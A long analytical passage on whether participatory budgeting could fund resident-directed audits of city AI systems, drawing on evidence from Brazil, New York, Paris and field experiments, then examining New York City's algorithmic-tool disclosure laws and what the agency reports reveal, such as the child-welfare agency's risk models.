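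Touchton and Wampler take this as a sign that governments and residents gradually learn to work together better. But some cities abandoned the process, presumably more often where it was going badly. The cities that remained after eight years would then look better than the newcomers even if no programme improved with age. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the data do not show how much each contributes.

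The mayor's party also mattered. Estimated spending on health and sanitation was 812 reais per person a year in cities with both participatory budgeting and a Workers' Party mayor, 275 reais in cities with participatory budgeting under another party's mayor, 234 reais in cities with a Workers' Party mayor but no participatory budgeting, and 192 reais in cities with neither. Gaps this wide are hard to reconcile with an average effect of 6 per cent, so the exact amounts deserve little weight. The ranking still makes sense, because participatory budgeting is likely to achieve more under a mayor who wants it to work.

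In a later study of infant mortality, Touchton and Wampler acknowledged that participatory budgeting may have started in cities where infant mortality was already low because of a local commitment to health care. They corrected for lasting differences between cities, as Gonçalves had done, and still found a substantial reduction. Research for *Democracy at Work* (2017), which covered more than 5,550 municipalities from 2006 to 2013, found that participatory institutions, social programmes and local administrative capacity could reinforce one another in reducing infant deaths. Administrative capacity presumably matters because a town has to be able to staff the clinics its residents vote for.

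The age of the programmes explains much of why Boulding and Wampler found so little. Only 12 Brazilian municipalities used participatory budgeting in the 1989–92 term, compared with 119 in the 1997–2000 term. Most of the programmes in data ending in 2000 were therefore at the stage where Touchton and Wampler later found no difference in spending. The choice of outcome also matters. Boulding and Wampler tested several indicators of well-being, while the later studies concentrated on infant mortality, which Touchton and Wampler chose partly because it can respond quickly to new spending. They thought it was too early to judge the effect on education.

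Together, the Brazilian studies provide fairly strong evidence that participatory budgeting shifts spending towards what residents ask for, by perhaps one to three per cent of a municipality's budget. The evidence that it saves infants' lives is weaker. Both conclusions hold only if no unmeasured change, such as the arrival of a reforming mayor, coincided with the introduction of participatory budgeting.

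### Council districts in New York

New York's version works on a much smaller scale. Each of the 51 city council members has about $5 million a year for capital projects (lasting assets such as buildings and equipment) in their district, and participating members put between 20 and 50 per cent of that to a vote. Four districts started in the 2013 fiscal year, and within six years there were 31. In April 2026, 22 districts put $22 million to a vote, according to the New York City Council (2026). Anyone aged 11 or over could vote.

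Two teams analysed the city's records of these capital projects and disagreed about whether participatory budgeting had changed what the city spent the money on. Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) published their arguments in *Thad Calabrese and Carolin Hagelskamp are debating*.

Hagelskamp, Silliman, Godfrey and Schleifer compared spending within and between districts from 2009 to 2018. They estimated that a district that adopted participatory budgeting spent about $300,000 more a year on schools, $250,000 more on public housing and $100,000 more on streets and traffic. It spent almost $350,000 less on parks and about $200,000 less on housing preservation and development, a separate category from public housing. The increase for schools is about 6 per cent of a member's yearly $5 million.

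Calabrese, Williams and Gupta found that districts with participatory budgeting paid for more projects of smaller average size, but did not move money from one type of service to another. They suggested that council members might be dividing the money among more projects to please more groups, while keeping control of where it went. They also gave a simpler reason for the small projects: members usually put only about $1 million to the vote.

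Hagelskamp's team argued that Calabrese's team had missed the shift because it merged the two kinds of housing. By Hagelskamp's figures, a $250,000 increase in one kind and a $200,000 fall in the other would leave a net change of only $50,000, which would be easy to miss. But merging the housing categories does not explain why Calabrese's team found no shift towards schools or away from parks, where the estimated changes were larger. Hagelskamp's team also had an extra year of data and generally used finer categories, which may explain the remaining differences. The evidence for a change in priorities is therefore weaker in New York than in Brazil.

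In both studies, the spending includes money that council members kept under their own control. Some members told researchers that the ballot had inspired them to fund extra projects, while others said they had used their remaining money to counterbalance the residents' choices. If residents vote to spend $500,000 on schools and a member then cuts $500,000 from their own school projects, total school spending does not change.

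Luck partly determines which projects win a vote, and Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina (2021), in *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools*, used this to compare schools and study what the money achieves. Residents' votes brought the winning schools more money from council members, but there was no evidence that the schools' finances or performance improved. The extra money may have interfered with the schools' own budgeting.

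Participatory budgeting might also make people more politically active. *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023) matched New Yorkers who had taken part with similar voters from districts without the process. Taking part increased the probability of voting in regular elections by an estimated 8.4 percentage points on average, and by more among young people, Black voters and those with lower incomes or less education. The matching relied on the characteristics in the data, so it probably could not account for a growing interest in politics, which might lead someone both to take part and to vote in regular elections. *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation* reports a smaller effect in Prague, where turnout in local elections rose by 3 percentage points in districts that introduced the process, relative to those that did not. That figure covers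 whole districts, including people who did not take part.

In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, higher turnout would do little to prevent the capture of AI oversight unless the new voters also knew something about the software their city uses.

### Randomised experiments

Random assignment deals with selection bias directly, because chance decides which places get the process. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes a randomized experiment conducted in 2005 and 2006 in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for infrastructure grants. Each village had to propose one general project and one chosen by women. In 32 villages, the projects were chosen at meetings, as usual, with about 48 people attending on average. In the other 17, residents voted by ballot, and about 79 per cent of those eligible took part.

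This large increase in participation made almost no difference to the general type of project chosen. Roads and bridges accounted for 59 per cent of the choices in the voting villages and 61 per cent in the others. The study covered so few villages that it could have missed a moderate shift. The women's projects did move towards poorer parts of the villages, but the types chosen came closer to what village leaders wanted.

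Villagers who had voted were nevertheless much more satisfied, even with the general projects. They also thought the choice was fairer and were more willing to contribute labour or materials. Olken collected these answers before anyone had decided which proposals to fund, so people were responding to how the village had chosen rather than to a finished project.

The experiment changed only how villages made the final choice. In both groups, smaller neighbourhood meetings had drawn up the list of options, and Olken suggests that leaders may have dominated those meetings in the poorer areas. A vote of the whole village cannot select a proposal that is not on the list. Similarly, residents could not vote for an audit of a benefits system if the people who prepared the ballot had never heard of the system.

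*Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (Beuermann and Amelina, 2014) reports a trial of how much help local governments need to run the full process. The trial covered 109 rural settlements in three regions of Russia. Of these, 22 received 36 hours of training, another 22 received the same training plus two full-time consultants for a year, and the remaining 65 received nothing.

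Training alone had no effect on participation, tax revenue, spending or satisfaction. With the consultants' support, more residents took part in decisions and the settlements collected more local tax, but on average their spending did not move towards residents' priorities. It did in Penza, the one region where settlements had governed themselves for ten years, with yearly spending on residents' top priorities rising by about $30 per person, or 177 per cent. Only some of the 22 supported settlements were in Penza, so this figure is based on few cases, and Penza may have differed from the other two regions in ways other than its experience of self-government.

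The largest recent experiment took place in a Chinese megacity. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 19 communities to participatory budgeting and 20 to carry on as before, and surveyed 7,851 residents six months after the start. Residents of communities with the process reported more civic activity of several kinds:

- Attendance at policy meetings was 4.7 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 2.1 to 7.3 points.
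- Voting in neighbourhood committee elections was 7.0 points higher, with an interval of 3.7 to 10.3.
- Volunteering was 12.2 points higher, with an interval of 9.2 to 15.2.

However, they were no more likely to petition the authorities (estimate −0.2 points, interval −1.1 to 0.8). They also saw no more need for improvement in their local government, although they did in the central government. People in a separate survey rated petitioning as the riskiest of the activities, and the process tended to have larger effects on the safer ones. These results are self-reported and come from an authoritarian country, where challenging officials can have serious consequences, so residents of a democracy might behave differently. But overseeing AI sometimes means challenging the agency that runs a system, and the experiment provides little evidence that the process encourages that kind of activity.

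Evidence from Kenya is more mixed. *Participation, Development, and Accountability* reports a survey of 9,928 people in four counties, who readily changed their policy preferences to match what the government was doing. That makes it harder for residents to hold officials to an independent standard. Yet in local budget meetings, residents questioned officials about missing projects. They could evidently check whether officials had kept a promise, even though their views on what officials should promise were easy to sway.

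### Applying the results to AI oversight

A city that let residents fund AI audits would probably have a mayor or council that already wanted the systems examined. If an agency then dropped a faulty tool, the same politicians might have forced it to do so without a residents' vote. Gonçalves's estimate for spending fell from 3.3 to 1.2 points when the comparison included only places that had chosen participatory budgeting. Researchers comparing a handful of cities with AI audits would have far less data to correct for this bias. *Living under a Democracy* argues that only Porto Alegre, the original case, had the political conditions to reverse its spending priorities as it did.

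The kind of service matters at least as much. Gonçalves observes that residents' requests might be biased towards works that are easy to see and monitor. Residents know whether their street has a sewer, and a delegate can inspect one under construction. Nobody can tell by looking whether the model at New York's child-welfare agency ranks families accurately, and a careless audit can look much like a careful one. Residents are therefore less likely to ask for an audit than for a sewer, and less able to judge the result. Giving residents money to spend can also increase surveillance as well as oversight. Security cameras for public housing were often on the ballot in New York's early votes, and they made some residents feel safer and others feel watched.

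Some checking, however, requires no technical skill. A delegate who knows nothing about machine learning can still ask whether the audit took place, whether the city published it and what the agency did about each recommendation. The Kenyan residents who asked about missing projects did much the same. This part of the Porto Alegre cycle would transfer to AI more easily than the choice of what to audit, if agencies had to answer the delegates.

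Participatory budgets also differ greatly in size. Wampler and Touchton (2014) report in *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened* that participatory budgeting in Brazil generally covered 5 to 15 per cent of a municipality's total budget. New York's $22 million is less than $3 per resident and roughly 0.02 per cent of a city budget of more than $100 billion, so it could not shift the city's overall spending by one to three per cent.

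This is less of a handicap for AI oversight, because examining software costs much less than building sewers. At the hypothetical price of $200,000 per assessment used earlier, $22 million would buy 110 assessments, if the rules on capital money allowed it. A more serious danger is that an agency would cut its own quality checks once residents were paying for some, just as a council member can offset a vote for schools. The audits residents paid for would then not increase the total amount of oversight.

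Residents would also need help to use the money well. In Russia, 36 hours of training achieved nothing by itself, even though the subjects were familiar, such as roads and water. Residents choosing between an audit of a fraud-detection model and a test of a chatbot would have more to learn. The successful groups in the trial had two full-time consultants, and the Philadelphia residents' council that Arnstein describes had its own paid staff. Some of a participatory budget for AI oversight would probably have to go to consultants or staff before residents could spend the rest sensibly.

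Satisfaction surveys would be a poor test of whether local democratic oversight of AI worked. Villagers in Olken's study were happier after a vote that barely changed the type of general project chosen, and an agency could similarly win approval for its AI systems by holding a ballot on minor questions. Better measures would be how many errors the audits found and how many the agency corrected.

These studies also offer little evidence on the power to stop an AI system. Residents in Brazil, New York and Indonesia chose which projects to add, but could not vote to end something an agency was already doing.

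## What participatory budgets have paid for, and whether they could pay for AI oversight

No participatory budget is known to have paid for AI oversight. Residents have voted for playgrounds, school toilets, sports grounds, police cameras and smartphone lessons. No project to audit an algorithm or review city software won in New York's council-district votes in 2025 and 2026, its citywide vote in 2026 or the Paris vote in 2025. Most of these programmes can spend money only on lasting assets, which rules out paying an auditor, so the results do not show that residents would reject such a project.

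### How much money residents control

In the older of New York's two programmes, council members let residents of their districts decide how to spend part of the members' capital money. More than 128,000 people voted in April 2026, the most since the process began in 2011, and they allocated almost $25 million, according to the New York City Council. The council had earlier announced at least $23 million from 23 members, but only 22 took part. Members can add money after the vote to fund more of the projects on the ballot, as one did in 2025.

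The number of voters has grown while the money has shrunk. New York City Council's *Cycle 5 Results*, from ten years earlier, list 67,000 voters and $38 million in 28 districts. That was about $570 per voter, compared with about $195 in 2026.

The newer programme, The People's Money, covers the whole city and pays for services. The Civic Engagement Commission, a city body that voters created in 2018, runs it with money from the mayor's expense budget. The programme had $5 million in its first cycle, $3.5 million in its second and $4 million in its third, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Annual Report* (2025). In 2026 it again had $4 million, and 134,418 people voted to choose 20 winning projects, according to the commission's *Winning Ideas*. Each of the city's two votes in 2026 drew roughly 1.5 per cent of its residents. Together, the two programmes' funds are a tiny part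 of the city budget, which Citizens' Committee for Children's *Overview of the New York City Fiscal Year 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026) puts at $125.8 billion.

About 73 per cent of People's Money voters in 2025 filled in an optional survey. Of these respondents, 58 per cent were women, 30 per cent were Black, 22 per cent were learning English and about 18 per cent were aged 11 to 17. The commission works through local organisations to reach such groups, and 86 per cent of the votes were cast on paper. Many of these voters probably know more about dealing with welfare offices and the police than the people who usually come to a council hearing, and that knowledge would help in deciding what to audit.

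Paris gives its residents far more. In 2014 the city promised them 5 per cent of its investment budget, or €426 million over the mayor's term (Ville de Paris, *Charte Paris Budget Participatif*, 2014). In 2025 the pot was €80 million, with at least a quarter reserved for projects that benefit working-class neighbourhoods (Ville de Paris, guide for applicants, 2025). That was about 4.7 per cent of the €1,718.4 million the city planned to invest that year (Ville de Paris, budget report, 2026). There were 162,395 votes, equal to at most about 8 per cent of the population, and 104 winners from 2,079 ideas (Ville de Paris, *Les lauréats 2025*, 2025).

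| Programme | Pot | Share of budget | Votes | What the money can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York council districts, 2026 | Almost $25 million | 0.02% of the city budget | Over 128,000 | Mostly buildings, equipment and street works |
| The People's Money, New York, 2026 | $4 million | 0.003% of the city budget | 134,418 | Services lasting up to a year |
| Paris, 2025 | €80 million | 4.7% of the investment budget | 162,395 | Investments with low running costs |

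The Paris figure somewhat overstates the residents' influence. The Council of Europe's *Participatory budget* points out that some winning projects are things the city already pays for regularly, such as school renovation. Barcelona held a citywide vote in 2021 on how to spend €30 million, also from investment money. Amsterdam's districts run the process themselves, and residents divide much smaller sums among neighbourhood projects.

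None of these cities matches the Brazilian programmes at their height. According to Wampler and Touchton, residents in Brazil could decide up to 100 per cent of a city's new capital spending. Porto Alegre spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on projects residents chose.

### From an idea to a finished project

The Connectivity Program for Seniors, a project in Queens, went through every stage of The People's Money. Residents suggest ideas online or at workshops, and the commission's staff check whether each idea meets the rules. An assembly in each borough then chooses which ideas go on the ballot. The commission selects each assembly's members by lot from volunteers, so that they roughly match the borough's population.

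The staff check eliminates most ideas. In the 2025 cycle, residents submitted about 3,700 ideas, and 437 reached the assemblies. The 107 assembly members spent 20 hours learning about and choosing among them, and put 46 on the ballots. Officials from six city agencies explained their services, but none was from the technology office, so an assembly considering an AI audit would have had nobody to ask about the city's systems.

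The seniors' project won 18,924 votes in 2024, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission. According to the ballot, it would connect isolated older people with the young and provide transport, technology and language help. The project received $170,000. The commission then invited local organisations to apply to run that year's 20 winning projects, received 83 proposals, and chose Community Mediation Services for the seniors' project.

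The organisation held 22 workshops, and more than 200 older people learned to use devices or took part in activities such as writing and weaving. One participant learned to use a tablet and got back in touch with family outside New York. The commission's account of the results does not mention transport. An audit could also lose scope between the vote and the contract, and residents who voted for a review of the software that checks benefit claims might get a series of workshops about AI instead.

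Agencies get involved much earlier in the council-district process. They vet proposals for feasibility and cost in November and again in January and February, according to Local Progress. Volunteers called budget delegates discuss with the agencies for about three months which proposals are viable and eligible, according to West Side Rag (2024). In one Manhattan district, volunteers and agencies cut 71 ideas to nine, West Side Rag (2022) reported.

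This works well for a playground, since the parks department knows what one costs and will have to maintain it. With an audit, though, the agency would help decide whether anyone examines its own system. If a project in The People's Money needs city staff or property, or substantial cooperation from an agency, the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rules* (2023) requires the commission to obtain that agency's agreement. An audit of the model that ranks child-welfare investigations would need records from ACS, so ACS could block it. The commission also makes the final decision on which projects to fund, although it must consider the number of votes.

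A project that needs nothing from an agency would avoid the problem. A non-profit could put several hundred questions to a city chatbot and publish the share it answered wrongly, or help families request records of how an automated system treated them. Such a project would be narrower than an audit with full access, but the agency could not refuse it.

A project can win the vote and still not be built. School officials told the council in March 2025 that about 10 per cent of the school projects its members had funded in the past five years were unfinished, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Uncompleted member projects from prior years* (2025). That figure includes projects that residents had not voted on.

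Nashville residents chose to put half a million dollars toward a greenway extension, but the parks department was slow to build it and moved the money elsewhere. A budget delegate complained that the department hadn't told the community or the local council member, WPLN's *Nashville's participatory budgeting funds will expire* reports. Residents would be less likely to notice if an AI audit they had chosen was never done than if a greenway was never built.

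### Why a capital budget cannot pay an auditor

A city usually borrows to pay for capital projects and repays the debt over many years, so it wants the projects to last. The council-district programme therefore funds physical infrastructure in public spaces that costs at least $50,000 and lasts at least five years. An auditor's salary would not qualify, because it pays for a year's work and leaves no asset. Paris similarly excludes ideas that would add too much to the city's running costs, and its guide gives staff pay as the first example (Ville de Paris, 2023).

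Software is a partial exception. New York's general rules for capital spending allow spending on technology with a useful life of three years, and even on some subscriptions, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Revision History* (2026). But officials explained at a council hearing that the rules do not cover maintenance and support once a system is running, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Explanation of capital eligibility requirements and ineligible spending* (2025). A city could probably use capital money to buy a tool that logs an AI system's decisions, but would need other money to pay someone to read the logs. The stricter rules of the council-district programme would probably exclude the tool as well.

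Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who questioned the officials at that hearing, had proposed external teams to oversee agencies' automated tools. Residents of her district cast the most participatory-budgeting votes in the city in 2026. They chose an auditorium upgrade, new auditorium seats and electrical work in a school library. The capital rules would have kept an AI audit off the ballot even if residents had wanted one.

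The People's Money, by contrast, accepts only expense projects, which can include salaries. A project must also serve groups such as immigrants, disabled people or students, or meet another need that residents identify. An audit of software that decides on benefits would plausibly qualify. Awards in 2026 ranged from $165,000 in Manhattan to $235,000 in Brooklyn. If an assessment cost $200,000, the hypothetical price used earlier, only a winning project in Brooklyn or the Bronx could pay for one.

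The main weakness is that the project must end within one fiscal year. Boston's participatory budget has a similar limit, since it comes from the operating budget but pays only for one-time projects, according to the City of Boston. One year may be enough to find errors in a system, but the agency then needs time to correct them, and somebody has to test the corrected version. ACS has probably retrained its child-welfare model at least once, and an audit of the old version would provide little information about the new one.

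Some organisations find other funding when the year ends. A Harlem group that ran a People's Money project for mothers won a grant to continue it. An audit team could try the same, but it would then answer to the new funder, and residents would have no say in what it examined next.

### Technology on the ballot

Security cameras are the clearest case of residents voting on surveillance. In 2025, three New York districts put $594,000 into police cameras, about 2 per cent of the $30 million that residents allocated that year, according to the New York City Council. One of the districts bought three cameras at $86,000 each. *Participatory Budgeting Results Just In* (Tannenhauser, 2023) reports that residents of Manhattan's Upper West Side had earlier voted $250,000 for cameras, and that two police precincts would choose some of the locations. The 2026 winners included cameras for a Queens school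 and $300,000 for a firefighting project called "Robotics Innovation", but no police cameras.

A police camera meets the conditions that an audit fails: it costs more than $50,000, lasts for years, and has an agency glad to install it. So the programme's rules favour buying surveillance equipment over checking how the police use it, even if residents would like both.

The winning projects in Paris's 2025 participatory budget included "intelligent" lighting in the 15th arrondissement and art, culture and digital activities in the 17th. Neither title suggests that the project would scrutinize the city's own systems.

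New Yorkers have proposed AI projects for The People's Money, but these would teach people to use the technology. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Bridging the Exponentially Growing Digital Divide of Generative Learning* describes a plan to send a van with tablets and internet access to poorer neighbourhoods and teach young children with AI tools. The Commission's *AI in Motion = aim* describes another resident's proposal for certified AI courses in public housing. Both proposals reached a borough assembly, so the rules evidently do not exclude AI as a subject.

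The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Media Literacy in the Age of AI* describes the closest idea to oversight, workshops to help adults understand the limits of AI and use it critically. The workshops might help a resident question a chatbot's answer, but the resident would not learn from them whether software had flagged their benefit claim.

None of these ideas won in 2026, though Queens residents funded a project in which teenagers teach older people to use smartphones. The People's Money is a better test of demand than the capital programmes, because an audit could have been on its ballot. It is still a weak one, because people rarely propose to examine systems they have not heard of.

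The commission accepted ideas for the next vote from 14 October to 18 November 2026, so the next chance to propose an audit will probably come in autumn 2027.

### Why programmes shrink or stop

Porto Alegre's process depended heavily on the party that created it. The Workers' Party lost the 2004 mayoral election after 16 years in office. Later mayors kept the assemblies but gave them less support, and a backlog of unbuilt projects grew. In 2017 the city suspended new rounds, saying it lacked the money for projects residents had already chosen. The assemblies later resumed. Mayors could weaken the process without abolishing it because they were free not to build the projects residents had chosen.

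Money was also the problem in Evanston, Illinois, where the council decided not to fund a cycle for 2024 while it was struggling to balance its budget, according to The Daily Northwestern's *New community group Open Democracy Evanston picks up where participatory budgeting left* (2024). Nashville's programme had relied on federal pandemic money that had to be spent by a deadline. By November 2025 the programme was gone, and many residents did not know it had ever existed, Marketplace's *Nashville let residents vote on how to spend tax dollars* (2025) reported. Celina Su, who studies participatory budgeting at the City University of New York, told the outlet that the programme "wasn't big enough for people to really notice".

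New York's council suspended participatory budgeting in 2020 because of Covid-19, in part since so many people voted on paper. Thirty-three council members took part in the last cycle before the suspension, and 22 took part in 2026. Each member chooses whether to take part, so a district can lose its budget vote when it elects someone new.

All this makes participatory budgeting a risky main source of money for AI oversight. Cities tend to cut participatory budgeting when money is short, which may also be when their agencies most want to replace staff with software. Few residents would miss the audits, just as few in Nashville missed the vote. Small programmes can become more visible by telling residents what became of earlier winning projects, as the City of Boston's *Ideas in Action Evaluation of the FY26 Cycle* (2026) recommends. For an audit, this would mean publishing which of its recommendations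 the agency had carried out.

### Other ways for residents to direct audit money

A city could reserve a share of its spending on technology contracts. New York already has a law that requires eligible construction projects to set aside 1 per cent of their budgets for public art. One per cent of a $20 million software contract would raise $200,000, enough for one assessment at the hypothetical price. A $500,000 contract would raise only $5,000, so the city would have to pool the money and spend it where the risk was greatest.

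The fund would grow as the city bought more software and would not depend on winning a vote each year. But a charge on contracts would miss systems that agencies build themselves, as ACS did. A charge on each agency's total technology budget would be harder to avoid. Agencies should not choose the auditors, since they would have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

A council grant would be quicker to arrange. In 2026, Council Member Harvey Epstein let residents of District 2 in Manhattan choose four non-profit programmes and gave each $15,000 from expense money. The council could fund an audit group in the same way without a new law. A $200,000 assessment would require 14 grants of that size, however, so council members would have to combine their money. The grant could also lapse each year. A non-profit has no right to see an agency's records, so a grant suits tests from outside, such as the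 chatbot test, better than an examination of a model's code and data.

The most promising arrangement is for the city to pay for a fixed number of audits each year and let residents help choose which systems to audit. In New York, the comptroller could draw up a list of systems with a plain description of each. An assembly of residents chosen by lot could hear from caseworkers, people the systems affect and the agencies, and rank the systems. The borough assemblies already do something similar with ideas for local services, and it takes them about 20 hours.

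The comptroller can examine agencies' records without their consent, so an agency could not veto the choice as it can under The People's Money. The auditors would be permanent staff, who could return a year later to check the repairs. The assembly could then meet again and ask the agency about each recommendation.

Professional auditors would probably be better than residents at judging how many people a system affects and how badly it could fail, which is an argument for letting them choose the riskiest systems to audit. Residents would add knowledge of where people are having trouble, and a public ranking would make it awkward for a mayor to protect a favoured agency from an audit. Residents might still pick a chatbot that everyone has used over a ranking model that hardly anyone knows about. The city could reduce that risk by letting residents choose half the audits and auditors the other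 half.

A hostile mayor or council could still cut the money. New York's charter offers one possible remedy. It guarantees the Independent Budget Office, which analyses the city's finances, at least a tenth of what the mayor's budget office receives. A similar guarantee for AI audits, tied to the city's technology spending, would protect their funding better than a yearly vote. But residents can't choose sensibly which systems to audit without a reasonably complete list of those their city uses.

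## What New York City's disclosure laws have revealed

New York City's agencies reported using 86 algorithmic tools in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. City law defines an algorithmic tool as software that analyses data to make or support decisions that materially affect the public. Residents can now read what each reported tool is for and what data it uses. But each agency decides which of its tools to report, and nobody routinely checks whether it has left any out. The council voted in November 2025 to create an office that would assess the tools, but a year later the city does not appear to have opened it.

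### A task force without a list of systems

The council made its first attempt in December 2017. James Vacca, a council member from the Bronx, had proposed that agencies publish the source code of their algorithms and let people test them with their own data. The much milder bill that passed set up a task force to study how agencies used algorithms. It was still the first measure of its kind in the country, according to Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017).

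Mayor Bill de Blasio returned the bill unsigned, and it became law because he had not vetoed it within 30 days. *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* (New York City Council, 2018) exempts information whose disclosure would interfere with police work, compromise public health or safety, or reveal something proprietary. Vendors commonly treat the workings of their software as proprietary, so the last exemption could have covered much of the software the city had bought.

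The task force included city officials, academics and advocates. Some of the outside members wanted a list of the systems in use to test their ideas on real cases. The city did not give them one, and the law did not entitle them to it. Tensions grew within the group, and some members openly criticised the city, according to techyes. The task force did not meet in public for nearly a year and took a year and a half to produce its report, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The report, published in November 2019, made general recommendations and did not include an inventory of systems.

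It is hard to write good rules for software you know little about. For instance, a rule requiring agencies to tell people how an algorithm scored them would work differently for a benefits calculation than for a model that picks child-welfare cases for internal review. The members probably didn't need a complete list, though, since a dozen detailed examples from different agencies would have exposed most of the difficulties.

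### An officer appointed under one mayor and cut by the next

De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order in November 2019, at the task force's suggestion. Engadget (2019) reported that the officer worked in the Mayor's Office of Operations, wrote guidelines and advised agencies, with help from one committee of city officials and another that included members of the public. The City of New York's order required a report every two years and gave the city 90 days to provide staff and other resources.

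The city also began to publish lists of its tools. Its list for 2021 had 21 tools, including six from the fire department and three from the police.

Eric Adams became mayor in January 2022 and cut the officer's post that year. The work moved into a new Office of Technology and Innovation, along with the city's other technology offices, according to City & State (2024). Because an executive order had created the post, Adams could remove it without the council's approval.

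In 2023 his administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. Two years later the technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish which ones it had completed. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". A spokesman for the office replied that it had convened experts, published preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions. None of these activities obliges an agency to do anything, so judged by the five powers, the plan did not set terms.

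The city kept publishing the yearly lists after the change of mayor. The council had passed Local Law 35 in December 2021 to make them compulsory, and the law took effect in January 2022, again without a mayor's signature.

### What agencies have to disclose

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, which compiles the lists, breaks the legal definition of an algorithmic tool into three tests, and a tool must pass all of them:

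- It uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
- It makes decisions about policies and how to carry them out, or helps staff to make them.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

One of the models at ACS, the city's child-welfare agency, clearly meets the law's definition. It uses machine learning to estimate which families receiving the agency's help are likely to apply to enter a homeless shelter within a year, and ACS uses the scores to help decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers. An ordinary spreadsheet fails the definition's first test, even if a caseworker uses it to decide who gets help. The law also excludes spellcheckers, calculators and tools for purely internal matters such as ordering office supplies.

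New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* requires agencies to disclose six things about each tool: its name and a brief description, its purpose, the type and source of its data, how the agency uses the results, any vendor's involvement, and the month the agency began using it. Agencies must name the vendor only "when feasible". They may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger public safety, interfere with an active investigation or break another law. The law has no separate exemption for proprietary information, which makes it stronger than Local Law 49.

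None of the six items concerns how well a tool works. An agency does not have to report error rates, differences between racial groups, costs, the number of people affected or whether those people know about the tool. The law also sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a tool out.

The technology office can ask agencies for more than the law requires, and has begun to do so. In the summer of 2025 it held four sessions in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people. Partly in response to their comments, it added questions about how autonomously each tool works, how often staff use it and whether it has a public web page. It also asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors.

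### What the entries reveal about one agency

An outsider can learn a lot from the ACS entries. Besides the model that selects investigations for review, ACS has several models for families receiving prevention services, which are meant to keep children safe at home. On day 10 of a case, one model estimates the chance that the family will be the subject of a substantiated investigation within two years. ACS uses this estimate when it evaluates the organisations that serve these families, so that organisations with harder cases are not judged unfairly. On day 14, a housing model estimates the family's risk of homelessness.

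After about 100 days, a third model again estimates the chance of a substantiated investigation. Senior staff use the results to decide which families' planning meetings should include an ACS specialist. A family that asks for or accepts help can therefore be scored for risk three times in little more than three months. A lawyer for such a family would have good reason to ask ACS what the scores were and who saw them.

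The list also discloses a change to the model that selects cases for review. The model used to score only families under investigation. ACS now handles a growing share of cases through a programme called CARES, in which staff work with a family without a formal investigation, and it has extended the model to these families. ACS also retrained the model because policies and practices had changed since the earlier data were collected. The agency now scores families it chose not to investigate, though it presents the extension as a technical update.

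The entries are much less useful for judging whether the models work. ACS tested the case-selection model on 205,241 past observations and the 100-day model on 34,862, but it does not give the results of either test. It had those results or could easily have calculated them, so requiring the agency to publish them would add little work and give an auditor a place to start.

The information also comes late. ACS began using the 100-day model in February 2025, and the list that includes it came out in March 2026. The law requires agencies to report only tools they have already used, so a council member who relies on the list can't object to a tool before an agency starts using it.

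### How to read the rise from 31 tools to 86

The counts since Local Law 35 took effect are as follows.

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one tool | Average tools per reporting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | 4.5 |

The 56 per cent increase in 2025 was the largest so far. Agencies are probably using more AI, but they may also have become better at recognising and reporting what they already had. The dates of first use can help to separate these explanations, because a tool that an agency first used in 2021 but first reported in 2025 is evidence of late reporting rather than growth. The technology office publishes the list as a dataset, so a researcher could check these dates for every tool.

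The health department, with 17 tools, and the Mayor's Office, with 12, account for a third of the total. The Mayor's Office reported none for 2021, although the city has reorganised some of its offices since then. The police department reported three tools in both 2021 and 2025.

A record 58 agencies took part in 2025, and 39 reported no tools. Those 39 include the departments of finance, buildings, probation and housing preservation, and the public housing authority. Some probably have nothing to report. Others may have decided that their software fails one of the three tests, or may not have searched thoroughly. The table of agencies lists a zero for each, without explanation. The zeros would be more informative if each agency briefly stated which tools it had considered and why it had excluded them.

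Some public bodies are missing from the disclosures. In October 2024 the technology office told the council that it had worked with 45 agencies in the previous cycle and was adding 24 more offices, including the council, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). That would make 69, but only 58 took part in 2025. The council, four of the five borough presidents and the public hospital system did not. Some of these bodies may fall outside the legal definition of an agency, but the council would be in a better position to demand full reports if it published its own.

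### Known uses that the list leaves out

At a hearing that month, Gutiérrez asked how the technology office made sure agencies' reports were complete. Alex Foard, speaking for the office, said that it gave agencies guidance and often discussed their submissions with them, but that the law left it to each agency to identify its tools. Each agency certifies its own compliance, and "we accept that certification", Foard said, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*. The office cannot independently verify every submission.

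Gutiérrez had found an apparent omission. The buildings department had reported no tools, although a state audit had described one for detecting defects in buildings' exterior walls. Foard could not explain the decision and agreed to revisit the matter. The department again reported none for 2025.

This may not be a simple failure to comply. Building owners hire private architects and engineers, known as qualified exterior wall inspectors, to check their façades and report to the department. If the inspectors use the tool, the department could argue that it does not use one itself, even though it relies on their reports. Or the department may have stopped accepting such results. Either way, residents can't tell from the list whether AI helps to decide if a wall is safe.

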